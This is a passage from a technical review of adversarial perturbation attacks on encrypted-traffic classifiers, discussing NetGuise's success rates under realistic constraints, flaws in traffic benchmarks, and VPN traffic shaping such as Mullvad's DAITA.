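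*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tests classifiers under packet-level limits of this kind. The classifiers decide from the first 30 packets of a connection, as a network operator blocking applications in real time would need to. The party perturbing the traffic controls both ends of a tunnel past the operator. It may pad and delay packets, within limits on size, bandwidth and delay, but may not shrink, reorder, add or remove any. It succeeds only if the classifier mistakes the connection for one particular permitted application.

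NetGuise chooses its changes based on the target and the packets of the connection, so it is not a universal method. Wu and colleagues tested it both with all 30 packets available before the first was changed, which is impossible on a live connection, and with only the packets that had already arrived. They also tested the universal method of Nasr and colleagues, which uses none of the packets. The averages in the table help measure what a universal perturbation loses in success rate.

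| Data set | NetGuise, all packets known | NetGuise, earlier packets known | Universal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VANT | 82.0% | 33.2% | 15.5% |
| UTMobileNet | 81.8% | 5.6% | 4.1% |

Most of the success came from knowing future packets. Knowing past packets helped considerably on VANT but hardly at all on UTMobileNet, where both realistic attacks nearly always failed. An operator who reads only the first column would greatly overestimate the danger to a classifier of live traffic.

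The universal method faced tighter limits here than against website fingerprinting, so its low scores are consistent with its results there. Against website fingerprinting, it could insert hundreds of packets at up to 5,000 possible positions, and usually any wrong label counted as success. Here it had 30 packets to work with, could not insert more, and had to produce a specific label. On VANT it also used more bandwidth than NetGuise, 19.8% against 3.0%. Wu and colleagues report that it took 37 milliseconds per connection to generate its changes, compared with 1.2 for NetGuise, but a relay can avoid that delay by computing the perturbations in advance.

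In another test, the classifier and NetGuise retrained in turn for four rounds. NetGuise still succeeded 43.5% of the time afterwards, against 17.8% for the best competing method. Retraining helped the operator but did not restore the classifier, whereas it did in the Tor experiment by Mathews and colleagues, where only the operator adapted. But the 43.5% comes from the setting in which NetGuise knew all the packets in advance. On a live connection, its success rate would start much lower and presumably end much lower too.

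The perturbations also succeeded substantially less often when the operator had the classifier examine more packets or rely less on features that padding and delays can change directly. Examining more packets delays the decision, however, and relying less on those features may lower accuracy on ordinary traffic. When Wu and colleagues moved NetGuise to a network from which it had no training traffic, it produced the target label 48% of the time and some wrong label more than 63% of the time, again with all packets known. An operator therefore cannot count on the perturbing party's ignorance of the local network for protection.

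### Whether the clean accuracy is sound

A drop in accuracy from 95% to 40% means little if the 95% came from a flaw in the data. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) discusses two such flaws in benchmarks for encrypted traffic. If researchers randomly split a data set by packet, packets from one connection can end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can recognise the connection without learning anything about the application. Header fields can also reveal the correct label when their values are specific to one computer, session or recording environment. Keeping all packets from a connection in the same set only partly fixes the first problem, because different connections may still share a device or session.

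The labels in traffic benchmarks may be wrong. *SoK: How Are Flows Labeled?* (2026) examines how 14 benchmark entries labeled their traffic. The researchers also collected reference data, in which 888 scripted browsing runs produced 85,732 connections, or about 97 per run. A single visit opens connections to many servers, so if a benchmark labeled them all with the visited site's name, it would train the classifier on many connections that visits to other sites also produce. The audit also cites earlier work in which identical packet sequences had conflicting labels, which limit the accuracy of any classifier. For example, if a tenth of all samples belong to pairs of identical sequences with different labels, no classifier can exceed 95% accuracy.

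In that earlier work, simple methods also matched complex ones once researchers removed duplicate samples and overlap between training and test data. The accuracy that a perturbation removes in tests may therefore be accuracy that the classifier never had on an operator's new traffic.

These flaws can make a classifier look more or less robust than it is. A classifier that relies on a header field will look robust because padding and delays don't change that field, but it may fail on traffic from another computer. One that has memorised particular connections may look fragile because small changes break the match. Testers should therefore remove identifying fields, split the data by device and recording session, and measure clean accuracy again before adding perturbations.

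These objections apply less to the website-fingerprinting results on Tor. Deep Fingerprinting takes only packet directions as input, so header fields cannot affect its results. Each example is a whole visit, so no visit can appear in both the training and test sets. The site labels come from the scripts that made the visits. Visits recorded close together may still resemble each other more than later ones would. Testing on traffic from a later week would measure the difference.

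### Traffic shaping in deployed services

In 2024, the VPN provider Mullvad began shaping users' traffic with DAITA ("Defence against AI-guided Traffic Analysis"), which makes all packets the same size and adds dummy packets between the user's device and the VPN server. Like the universal perturbations of Nasr and colleagues, DAITA works on live connections without advance information about upcoming packets and needs both ends of the tunnel to cooperate.

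Making packets equal in size removes all information about individual sizes, no matter which classifier the observer uses or how often it is retrained. A universal perturbation instead exploits the weaknesses of a trained classifier and may leave the information in place, as Mathews and colleagues found for Tor traffic. However, equalizing sizes can add a lot of traffic. If half the packets carry 80 bytes and half 1,400, padding them all to 1,400 increases the traffic by 89%. Tor already sends cells of equal size, so equalizing sizes would offer little extra protection there.

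Dummy packets are harder to judge because their effect depends on whether a classifier can learn to ignore them. Deep Fingerprinting learned to ignore those added by WTF-PAD, but that result may not apply to DAITA, which uses different rules on a different network. Anyone comparing DAITA with a universal perturbation should therefore retrain the classifier on traffic shaped by each, at equal bandwidth and delay.
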